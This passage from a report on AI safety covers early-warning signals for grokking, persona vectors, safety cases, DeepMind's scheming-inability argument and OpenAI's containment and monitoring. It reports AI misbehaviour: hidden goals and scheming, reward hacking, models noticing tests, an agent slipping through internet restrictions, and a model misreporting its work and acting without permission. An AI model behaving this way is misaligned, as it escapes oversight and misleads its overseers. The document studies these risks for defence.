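If a developer has promised to have safeguards ready before a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer has to notice in time that the model is approaching it. Ordinary tests may give too little notice when the ability arrives suddenly. The circuit for modular addition began to form thousands of training steps before test results improved, so researchers have looked for an internal signal that developers could read during training, without first analysing the finished network. In 2026, several researchers reported finding such a signal in small networks. The usefulness of these signals would depend on how much notice a developer needs.

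### How much notice a threshold needs

A capability threshold works like a tripwire, but nobody examines a model continuously, so some time passes before anyone sees a warning sign. More time passes while the developer responds, for example by pausing the run or tightening security around the weights. A warning is sure to come in time only if

lead > interval between checks + time to respond,

where the lead is the time from the first appearance of the signal to the arrival of the ability.

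Suppose a team checks for the signal every 500 steps and needs 300 steps to respond. In the worst case, the signal appears just after the check at step 10,000, so the team sees it at step 10,500 and finishes responding at step 10,800. If the ability follows the signal by 600 steps, it arrives at about step 10,600, 200 steps before the team finishes. If it follows by 1,600 steps, the team finishes about 800 steps before it arrives.

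If the signal is equally likely to appear anywhere between two checks, a lead of 600 steps would still be enough 60% of the time, because the team needs the next check to come within 300 steps of the signal. Checking every 250 steps would make that lead enough every time.

For a company, the response can take months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did in February 2026 as a precaution. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The two decisions came just under seven months apart. A company that needed six months to prepare for the higher level, and tested for it every two months, would have needed a warning eight months ahead, before it had a model at the lower level. (The dates also reflect how cautiously OpenAI judged each model, so they are only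 a rough guide to how fast the ability itself grew.)

A developer can get some extra notice from better tests, without looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a dispute over whether sudden abilities are partly an effect of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a right answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who tracked the probability of each token would have seen steady improvement before the jump. Some transitions are abrupt even in continuous measures, so scoring doesn't explain every case. But a continuous score takes little work to compute, and an internal signal is worth the extra effort only if it gives more notice than the score does.

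### The curvature of the loss landscape

The loss landscape is a picture of training in which every setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how curved the landscape is around the network's current position. From the same weights, Xu takes one training step on a batch of examples, A, and then one on another batch, B. Xu then goes back and takes the two steps in the opposite order. If the slopes were the same everywhere, both routes would end in the same place. The signal, called the commutator defect, is

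defect = (distance between the two end points) / (length of step A × length of step B).

For example, a network might have a single weight, which starts at 1, and a step size of 0.1. The slope of the loss equals the weight on batch A and is always 1 on batch B. Stepping on A and then B takes the weight from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8. Stepping on B and then A takes it from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The end points are 0.01 apart and both first steps were 0.1 long, so the defect is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1.

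A team could calculate this during training because it requires no knowledge of any circuit. Xu raises an alarm when the defect exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor of 20. Both cut-offs come from Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic, in which the signal appeared 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. By the calculation above, 600 steps of warning could be too short, but 1,600 would be enough.

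Xu then applied the same cut-offs to two new tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and counts how many are open. On SCAN, 12 of 13 networks grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of them, and the other grokked without an alarm. On Dyck, 15 of 16 grokked, and Xu's table lists an alarm before all 15, although the number given in the text is 14. The alarms came between 200 and 112,000 steps before grokking.

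The length of the lead depends heavily on when one counts the ability as having arrived. For these results, Xu waited until accuracy on unseen examples reached 98% at three checks in a row. Xu also reanalyzed six of the networks, counting from the first check at which accuracy reached 95%. The average lead then drops from about 4,700 steps to 800 for the three networks on Dyck, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. A model that could break into half the companies it attacked would already be dangerous, so even the 95% threshold is too late for safety, and the useful lead is probably shorter still.

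The alarm also gives little indication of when the transition will come. At one learning rate on Dyck, the alarm went off in three networks at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and they grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively, so the network with the earliest alarm grokked last.

Xu does fit a formula to the leads. For SCAN it is

lead ≈ 0.149 × (step at which the network groks)^1.18.

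Nobody can use it directly as a forecast, because its input is the step a forecaster wants to know. It also fails for slow runs. Above about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than the whole run, which is impossible. For the slowest SCAN network, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, while the real lead was 112,000.

The alarm remains largely untested for false positives. Xu reports none among six networks trained without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them grokked. But a false positive would be a network that sets off the alarm and then never generalises, and Xu doesn't report how often that happened. In the earlier study, the curvature of networks that never grokked still grew 30 to 50 times, well past the ten-times cut-off, so some of them may have set off the alarm if they also passed the floor of 20.

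### Signals in the network's representations

Just before its output layer, a network represents each input as a list of numbers. Two other groups looked for a warning in how these lists are arranged.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how many directions the lists spread out in. They find what share of the variation lies along each of d independent directions, p₁ to p_d, and calculate

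spectral entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d.

With four directions, spectral entropy is 1 if all four have equal shares, 0.5 if two share everything equally, and 0 if one has it all. A fall therefore means the network is concentrating its representations in fewer directions.

Their main experiment used ten small transformers learning addition modulo 97. Entropy started at about 0.78 and fell slowly. In all ten networks, a drop of more than 0.05 over five checks came before grokking, by 1,020 steps on average. The researchers calculate that this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. On a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the same criterion gave advance warning in only five of ten networks. The researchers attribute this to the shorter runs, which leave little time to detect a drop over five checks.

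They also propose a critical entropy of 0.609, below which grokking follows. This figure is the average entropy of the same ten networks at the moment each one grokked. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so the network at 0.654 grokked before its entropy had fallen to the supposed warning level.

Unlike an alarm, their forecasting formula does attempt to say when:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65.

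At an entropy of 0.70, the forecast is that grokking is about 4,700 steps away. The researchers put the margin of error for a single network at roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the network might be about to generalise or might have more than 10,000 steps to go. The average error they report, about 4%, applies to forecasts made at the last moment before grokking. Their average advance warning of 12,370 steps is counted from when the forecast first came within 20% of the truth, and nobody could have recognised that point at the time.

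Truong and colleagues looked for a false alarm and found one. They trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the critical value, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, so an alarm based on entropy would have been wrong for this kind of network. A fall in entropy may well be part of how transformers grok, though. Preventing the fall by mixing the representations of different examples delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps.

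Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how well the network separates inputs that have different answers. The measure is

ILDR = (average squared distance between the centres of different answers) / (average squared distance of each example from its own centre).

If the centres are on average 4 units apart by this measure and the examples 2 units from their own centre, the ratio is 2. If the centres move to 9 units apart and the examples to 1 unit from their own centre, the ratio rises to 9. Golwala measures the ratio at step 3,000 and raises the alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times that value. Golwala chose the 2.5 cut-off using one network that was not part of the main tests, and then kept the cut-off fixed.

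In eight networks learning multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy reached 95%, with an average of 950. When a team has one run to protect, the shortest plausible lead matters more than the average. If the team needs 800 steps of warning, the alarm would have come too late in two of these eight runs (500 and 700 steps) and with no steps to spare in a third.

Other tasks and settings gave very different leads, each measured on a single network. The lead was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division, and 14,800 for combining rearrangements of five objects. With training on 50% of the multiplication table instead of 30%, the lead was zero, and at 40% the alarm came 500 steps late. Golwala suggests that with plenty of data the network reorganises and generalises at almost the same time. A simpler explanation is that these two networks grokked at steps 3,100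 and 3,000, so the baseline reading at step 3,000 came too late to give any warning.

Golwala went further than the others by testing a response to the alarm. In three networks, cutting weight decay to a tenth of its value when the alarm sounded delayed grokking from an average of about 5,600 steps to 16,300. In another three, cutting the learning rate to a tenth stopped two from grokking within 20,000 steps. This is a small example of acting on an alarm to delay the change it warns of. But Golwala didn't make the same changes at other times for comparison, and much of the delay may have come from the changes themselves rather than their timing. The study also doesn't report how often the alarm sounds in networks that would never generalise.

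The measure has two practical drawbacks. Calculating it every 100 steps added 41% to the training time, and calculating it every 500 steps added about 8%. It also requires held-out examples sorted by their correct answers, which a developer could prepare only for an ability it already knew how to test.

### Predicting the onset from the training settings

It is also possible to forecast grokking without measuring anything inside the network. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set up 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, using small networks without attention. Of the 356 that finished training, 297 grokked. The fitted relationship was

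steps to grokking ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64.

Doubling the share of the table used for training makes grokking happen about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width makes it happen only about 1.2 times sooner. A network that grokked after 20,000 steps should therefore take about 5,000 with twice the data.

This kind of forecast gives the longest possible warning, because anyone can make it before training starts. It explains about 73% of the variation in timing (on a logarithmic scale) among the runs that grokked. Kataria fitted it to those runs afterwards, so it still needs testing on new ones. It also doesn't predict whether a network will grok, only when it will if it does. Nearly all networks grokked when weight decay was 1.0 or higher, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1.

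*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* derives the delay in a simple model whose inputs have one faint feature that determines the answer and many irrelevant ones. The network quickly fits its training examples with the irrelevant features, then slowly learns the faint one, in a time roughly inversely proportional to that feature's strength. Simulations agree with the predicted times. But nobody knows what strength to assume for an ability that no model has yet shown.

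| Study | What it measures | Main tests | Lead | Cut-off fixed before the test runs? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Curvature of the loss landscape | SCAN, 13 networks; Dyck, 16 | 200 to 112,000 steps; one transition missed | Yes, in an earlier study | Not counted |
| Truong and colleagues | Spectral entropy | Addition, 10 networks; rearrangements, 10 | 1,020 steps on average for addition; warned in 5 of 10 on rearrangements | The critical value came from the test runs | One, in a network without attention |
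| Golwala | Separation of different answers | Multiplication, 8 networks | 500 to 1,300 steps | Yes, on one separate network | Not tested |
| Kataria | Training settings only | 356 networks, of which 297 grokked | The whole run | Formula fitted afterwards | Cannot say whether a network will grok |

Fixing the cut-off beforehand makes the results of Xu and Golwala more convincing than an ordinary look back through checkpoints. But neither study reports the false-alarm rate a developer would need to decide whether to stop an expensive run. How much that rate matters depends on the consequences of a wrong forecast. Barez and colleagues describe how Stella Biderman and co-workers weighed these consequences when forecasting which passages a model would memorise. Biderman's team argued that a forecaster should above all avoid misses, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage,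 while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A false alarm during a frontier run would cost far more, so a developer would need to know the rates of both misses and false alarms.

### Precursors in language models

In a few studies of language models, an internal structure appeared before the ability it supports. Angelica Chen and co-workers studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. Attention heads began to link grammatically related words during a sharp drop in the loss, and the models improved on a test of grammar only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern, the improvement came later. Similarly, Nicolas Zucchet and co-workers found that when models learned facts, performance stayed flat for a long time while circuits for recalling the facts formed, and then rose quickly.

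Barez and colleagues take these two cases as evidence that an internal warning can come before a behavioural one. The grammar case looks easier to use in practice, because a linguist can say in advance which words in a sentence are related, and a team could watch from the first training step for attention heads that link them. It is much harder to say what attention should look like in a model about to learn to plan a cyberattack.

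A more general measure might avoid the need to know what to look for. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes how much room there is to change the weights around their current setting without raising the loss much. Suppose we count as acceptable all nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as

volume ∝ ε^LLC.

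With a single weight x and a loss of x², the range of x that keeps the loss below ε is proportional to ε^(1/2). The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent, 1/2. A loss of x⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so the range is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller divides the first range by four and the second by two. A low LLC means that many slightly different settings do about equally well, which researchers read as a sign of a simpler solution.

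Jesse Hoogland and co-workers estimated the LLC throughout the training of small transformers and found that its changes coincided with recognisable stages in the model's development. George Wang and co-workers calculated a version for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, although the researchers had not specified the types in advance. The method also led them to a previously undescribed circuit that memorises common combinations of tokens even when other tokens come between them. That makes the LLC interesting for safety, because the most worrying mechanism may be one that nobody has thought of. But researchers can tell from a change in the LLC only that something in the model has changed, and they still have to find out what. Calculating it for each head takes a lot of computation, and researchers have done so only in toy models.

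In most of this work, the researchers looked for signs of a change they already knew had happened. Barez and colleagues therefore regard nearly all the evidence for internal early warning as retrospective, including the evidence for the LLC. In their November 2026 survey, they write that they know of no case in which the LLC predicted a transition in advance.

Barez and colleagues propose a loop for using a signal during a live training run. The team first decides what range is acceptable for a chosen quantity and what it will do if the quantity leaves that range. It then monitors the quantity at each checkpoint. If the quantity leaves the range, the team changes the data or the training, or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, and then tests whether the ability is gone and stays gone as training continues. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole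 loop at scale.

### Screening fine-tuning data with persona vectors

The closest thing to a working early warning concerns a model's character rather than its abilities. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, flattering the user, or making things up. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed how to find such a vector automatically from a written description of the trait. When they fine-tuned models, changes in character correlated closely with movement along the corresponding vector.

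They could also use the vector before fine-tuning began. They ran the proposed training texts through the model and measured how far the model's activity pointed in the direction of the trait:

score = (activity · vector) / (length of the vector).

Suppose the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. A text that produces activity of (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and one that produces (−1, 1) scores (−3 + 4)/5 = 0.2. A team worried about the trait would look at the first text before the second. According to Barez and colleagues, this method flagged both whole datasets and single examples that would induce a trait.

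This is excellent by the lead-time calculation, because the warning comes before the first training step and the response can be as simple as removing some texts. The researchers also tried pushing the model's activity along the vector during fine-tuning. This reduced how much of the trait the model acquired, presumably because the weights no longer had to change as much to fit the data.

Persona vectors work because someone has already named the trait and found its direction in an existing model. They therefore offer little help with a new ability, which may not have a direction yet. They could also miss traits that spread through innocent-looking data. Barez and colleagues mention experiments in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias by training on number sequences the other had written. Such data would be a hard and useful test of the method.

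Fine-tuning a model on narrow, harmful data can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. Features related to persona vectors help predict which fine-tuned models will show it. A 2026 study by Abahana and co-workers used signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and the variety of the model's outputs to predict reward hacking at later stages of training. The predictions had an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That may be accurate enough to decide which runs to examine more closely, but it is hardly enough to clear a run as safe.

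### Forecasts that use no mechanism

The most practical forecasts of abilities so far come from models' behaviour. In 2024, Charlie Snell and co-workers found a way to predict an ability using models too small to have it. They fine-tuned small models on the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. The more fine-tuning data they used, the weaker the model could be. By fitting this relationship, which they call an emergence law, they could predict whether a larger model would have the ability without fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues report that the predictions extended to models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

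A developer that quadruples its computing power every year would get about a year's notice, more than the seven months between OpenAI's two decisions on cybersecurity. A developer that jumps straight to ten times the computing power would be outside the tested range, which extends only to four times. The method also needs training examples of the ability, which a company can assemble for known kinds of cyberattack but not for a danger that nobody has imagined.

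Erik Jones and co-workers studied a different forecasting problem in 2025: how a finished model will behave when users send it far more requests than its developer could test. For each test request, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful response, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose the highest probability is 1 in a million among 100 requests, 1 in 100,000 among 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest probability among ten million requests will be 1 in 10.

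They could extrapolate in this way to a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled. A developer could use such a forecast to choose safeguards before releasing a model widely. The forecast would not help with the next checkpoint, because more training changes the probabilities.

Emergence laws and continuous test scores don't use circuits, and both produce claims that researchers can check. An explanation could still improve them. For example, if two small models showed the same ability through different mechanisms, a developer would have reason to put less trust in a trend drawn through both. But researchers should compare the lead time and errors of any internal signal proposed as an advance warning of an ability with those of both methods.

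Any forecast from a single training run also reflects that run's peculiarities. Oskar van der Wal and co-workers compared runs that differed only in their random seeds. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, but a few runs deviated substantially. A developer usually trains a frontier model only once, so the developer won't know whether that run is an exception.

### Watching a frontier run as it happens

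Outside researchers have recently begun to work on frontier models while they are being trained. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company said the first assessments will focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use".

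Goodfire's assignment comes closest to the kind of monitoring described here. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. They will report mostly to OpenAI's researchers, who can use the findings to make changes, and Goodfire says it will publish what it learns as the work goes on.

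The other three assignments also concern training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and can sample checkpoints from the run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning if it did so. Transluce, which studies how to evaluate AI systems, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

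How much warning these teams can give depends partly on the terms. The time between sets of checkpoints is the interval in the lead-time calculation, and the response time depends largely on OpenAI's willingness to act on a finding. A team that received checkpoints once a week could not promise to catch a signal that appeared only three days before the capability, however good its tools were.

Critics think the access is too limited. The newsletter thezvi points out that the engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement is a retreat from Altman's pledge and makes it easy for the company to hide things. The newsletter still welcomes the agreements as a first step, but says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. A supplier has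 a reason to publish the warnings that came true, so anyone citing the results would also need to see the warnings that didn't.

As thezvi describes them, the four assignments concern behaviour and safeguards, and none involves forecasting when an ability will appear. Adding a forecast would take little work. Before the next stretch of training, Goodfire could write down which signal it will watch, the cut-off, the test for whether the ability has appeared, and the range of training steps in which it expects that to happen. Another assessor, such as METR, could keep the document until the stretch was over, then count the false alarms and the abilities that appeared without an alarm. Even if ten such forecasts were all correct, the true success rate could still be as low as 69%, but developers would finally have a record of warnings given in advance.

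## Using a mechanistic explanation in a safety case

An audit finding or a warning signal should change a release decision only if someone can explain why it bears on that decision. In a safety case, the developer writes this reasoning down so that others can check it for mistakes. A mechanistic explanation can support some steps of that reasoning much better than others.

### The parts of a safety case

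A claim is a statement about a particular system in a particular use. Evidence is what the developer has observed, such as test results, and the argument gives the reasons this evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

Suppose a company wants an AI model to review its engineers' code for security flaws. It claims that the model reports the serious flaws it finds. Its evidence is a test in which the model reported 98 of 100 flaws planted by testers. Its argument is that planted flaws resemble real ones and that the model works the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If an engineer discovers that the model found a real, serious flaw and didn't report it, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim is false. If she discovers instead that the model can tell planted flaws from real ones, she has an undercutting defeater, which means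 the test no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. If the developer does neither, somebody has to estimate the remaining risk and openly accept it.

A mechanistic explanation can enter this example in four places:

- as evidence, if researchers identify the components that lead the model to report a flaw and show that disrupting them stops the reports;
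- as part of the argument, if they show that the same components do this work for planted flaws and real ones;
- as a defeater, if they find that the model internally registers planted flaws as a test;
- as an answer to that defeater, if they suppress this recognition and the model still reports the flaws.

An explanation can probably add the most by connecting the tests to real use, because more tests of the same kind cannot make that connection.

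### One audit, three claims

Suppose the company worries that the model has a hidden goal, meaning one it pursues while concealing it from the people who run it. Auditors have examined the checkpoint saved on 1 June, and the company wants to use their work to support three claims. The table gives the best sentence the company could honestly write for each. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Supporting sentence | Strongest defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
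|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** The 1 June checkpoint does not pursue a hidden goal when it reviews code. | "Our auditors found no hidden goal. With the same tools and time, they found 17 of 20 goals that another team had planted in copies of the model." | A goal that arose naturally may be harder to find than a planted one. | Detection rates for goals planted in several different ways, and a second audit by people with different tools |
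| **B.** No later checkpoint of this run will pursue one in the same use. | "We continued the training 20 times on the planned data. The mechanism behind the model's honest reports survived every time." | Training may build a new mechanism alongside the old one. | Full audits of the trial runs, and a new audit before any later checkpoint goes into use |
| **C.** The model we train next year will not pursue one either. | "Before training each of our last five models, we recorded whether an audit would find a hidden goal. We were right every time." | The next model may differ from those five in a way that matters. | Correct forecasts for models that differed just as much from their predecessors, including some forecasts of trouble |

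The strength of Claim A depends almost entirely on the detection rate. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and that the auditors never report a goal that isn't there. If the auditors would find 85% of natural goals, the rate they achieved on planted ones, a clean audit lowers the chance to 1.6%. If they would find only 12%, the chance falls only to 8.9%. The lower rate is plausible because AI agents with a natural language autoencoder achieved it on one model with a planted goal, without access to the model's training data.

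For Claim B, full audits could reveal whether any of the 20 trial runs had produced a dishonest mechanism, but 20 is a small sample. If each run had a 14% chance of producing a hidden goal, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 produced one.

The company can also avoid much of the prediction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The safety case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, including after updates. Any change to the model, the software around it or its permissions triggers a new evaluation. Until the agent passes, it can propose code but cannot add it to the product. RobotCorp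 therefore doesn't have to predict what the next version will be like, as long as no version can add code before passing the evaluation.

Claim C is the hardest to support, and five correct forecasts support it less than they appear to. If none of the five models had a hidden goal, someone who always answered "no" would also have been right every time. The company needs at least one case in which it forecast a hidden goal and then found one.

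In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. Even a perfect explanation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour could not have supported the claim that its successor would be at least as honest.

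### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be capable of sabotage. One relied on interpretability, another on monitoring and restricting the model, and the third on the incentives that training had given the model. The sketches described evidence that Anthropic hoped to have one day, so they show how people expected to use interpretability but not that it worked.

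Google DeepMind published a fuller argument with actual test results in 2025, and it used no interpretability. Mary Phuong and co-workers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argued in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how people oversee it and being able to use that knowledge.
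2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

For the second step, they relied on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. This is called an inability argument, because it rests on what the model can't do, whatever its goals. The two main alternatives are a control argument, that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, and an alignment argument, that the model would not try to cause it.

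Stephen Barrett had earlier led an outside review of this case, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the tested abilities, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

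One reason is that the tests overlapped. In nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon, even if it understood its situation well.

The reviewers also challenged the first step, in which DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and to Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight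 Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike, the better example, shows that a single change can do enormous damage once it has passed a company's normal checks, so a model in the right position might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

Interpretability could have helped with one of the reviewers' objections. A model that fails a test of situational awareness may lack that awareness, or may have it and not act on it. Behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which, and the reviewers note that DeepMind did not examine the model's internal states. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered internally that it was being tested without mentioning it. Similar evidence about DeepMind's model would have been directly relevant.

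Another objection was that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The reviewers drew up a plausible picture of the deployed system with 11 components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. A model with little situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions or from notes saved in its memory during earlier sessions. A circuit analysis would leave the same gap, because it also covers only the language model.

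The reviewers argue more generally that behavioural testing alone cannot establish that a highly critical system is safe. In conventional industries, engineers typically have to show that a failure capable of severe harm has a probability of about one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence from tests alone would take about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers therefore also use other evidence, such as the reasoning behind the design. Nobody designed the circuits in Gemini, so a mechanistic explanation is the closest thing to a design rationale that a developer could offer.

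DeepMind also extended its conclusion to immediate successors of the model within four months, which is something like Claim C, but its evidence was suited to Claim A. The reviewers objected that DeepMind gave no measurable condition for when the case would stop applying, even though developers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances.

The reviewers found that the case did not justify its conclusion, and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field. They found no proof that Gemini was unsafe, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had published it as research. They still called the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, several of which DeepMind had listed itself.

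### Safety cases for training runs

The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 have to support claims like Claim B, because they come before a training run continues. They would cover training for alignment, the security of the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model runs), and monitoring. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account of the guidelines, someone from outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

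The dissent report is an organised search for defeaters. An incomplete explanation is useful there because the report's author needs to find only one mechanism that the training team has overlooked.

OpenAI also wants investigators to look for the root cause of serious misbehaviour by changing parts of the training or rerunning the model from selected points. The investigators' explanation could support the next safety case if, before retraining, they wrote down how much they expected a change such as removing faulty examples to reduce the behaviour.

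By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. In effect, OpenAI's safety argument now depends less on the claim that the model will not try to do harm and more on the claim that it will not be able to reach anything important.

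This exchange is sensible because engineers know far more about isolating computers than about the goals of neural networks. But the new claim also includes a forecast, since the sandbox has to contain checkpoints more capable than today's. OpenAI tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, but it can only use the models it has now. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in the internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question.

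Interpretability already has a place in these arrangements, mainly as a source of detectors. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Such a classifier can work even if nobody knows how training produced the behaviour, so a safety case can cite its measured error rates without the explanation.

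According to the newsletter thezvi, the September proposal would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but it might not be enough. A lot depends on whether the people with a veto ever use it when no alarm has been triggered.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The evidence discussed so far is a matter of degree, but a mechanistic explanation can also support a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and co-workers trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest number in a short list, then used mechanistic explanations to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

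A network that takes lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. The method is infeasible for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about six billion billion sequences of only four tokens.

A shorter proof has to deal with many inputs at once, and for this Gross and co-workers used their explanation of the network. Its single attention head gives most of its attention to the largest number in the list and copies that number to the output. In simplified form, the lead of the right answer over any wrong one is at least

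lead ≥ a × g − (1 − a) × h,

where a is the smallest share of attention that the largest number can receive, g is the least that copying it can favour the right answer, and h is the most that the other numbers can favour a wrong one. One can calculate all three from the weights for a whole group of inputs. If a is 0.9, g is 10 and h is 12, the lead is at least 9 − 1.2 = 7.8, so the network gets every input in the group right, and nobody has to run any of them. If a is only 0.5, the calculation gives 5 − 6 = −1. The network may still be right on most of that group, but the proof cannot show it and has to count the whole group as wrong. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of all inputs in groups where the lead is positive.

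One version of the proof needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, at most 64³ (about 262,000) of them. It guaranteed an accuracy of about 98%, and the true accuracy was above 99%. Across the 102 strategies that Gross and co-workers tried, shorter proofs depended on understanding more of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. This makes the method an unusually strict test of an explanation, because leaving out something important lowers the guaranteed accuracy, however convincing the explanation sounds.

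Scaling up is difficult because of small irregularities in the weights, which the explanation treats as noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push towards the same wrong answer. A hundred irregularities of up to 0.1 each could add up to 10, but with random signs their total would typically be about 1. In a deep network, each layer can also magnify the possible error from the layer before. If each layer doubled it, the worst case would grow about a trillionfold over 40 layers, and the proof would stop guaranteeing anything useful long before the last layer. Gross and co-workers identify these compounding errors as a key challenge for the approach.

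A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system and its specification meet people's needs. "Gives the largest of four numbers" is easy to specify, but nobody has managed to write "does not pursue a hidden goal" as a formula. Even a much better proof method therefore could not yet establish Claim A.

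The guarantee applies to one set of weights and no longer holds once training changes them. However, Gross and co-workers applied the same strategies to networks trained from different random starting points, so in a small enough model a developer could recalculate the guarantee for each new checkpoint. This would quickly show when the mechanism had gone, though it would not predict whether the mechanism will survive further training.

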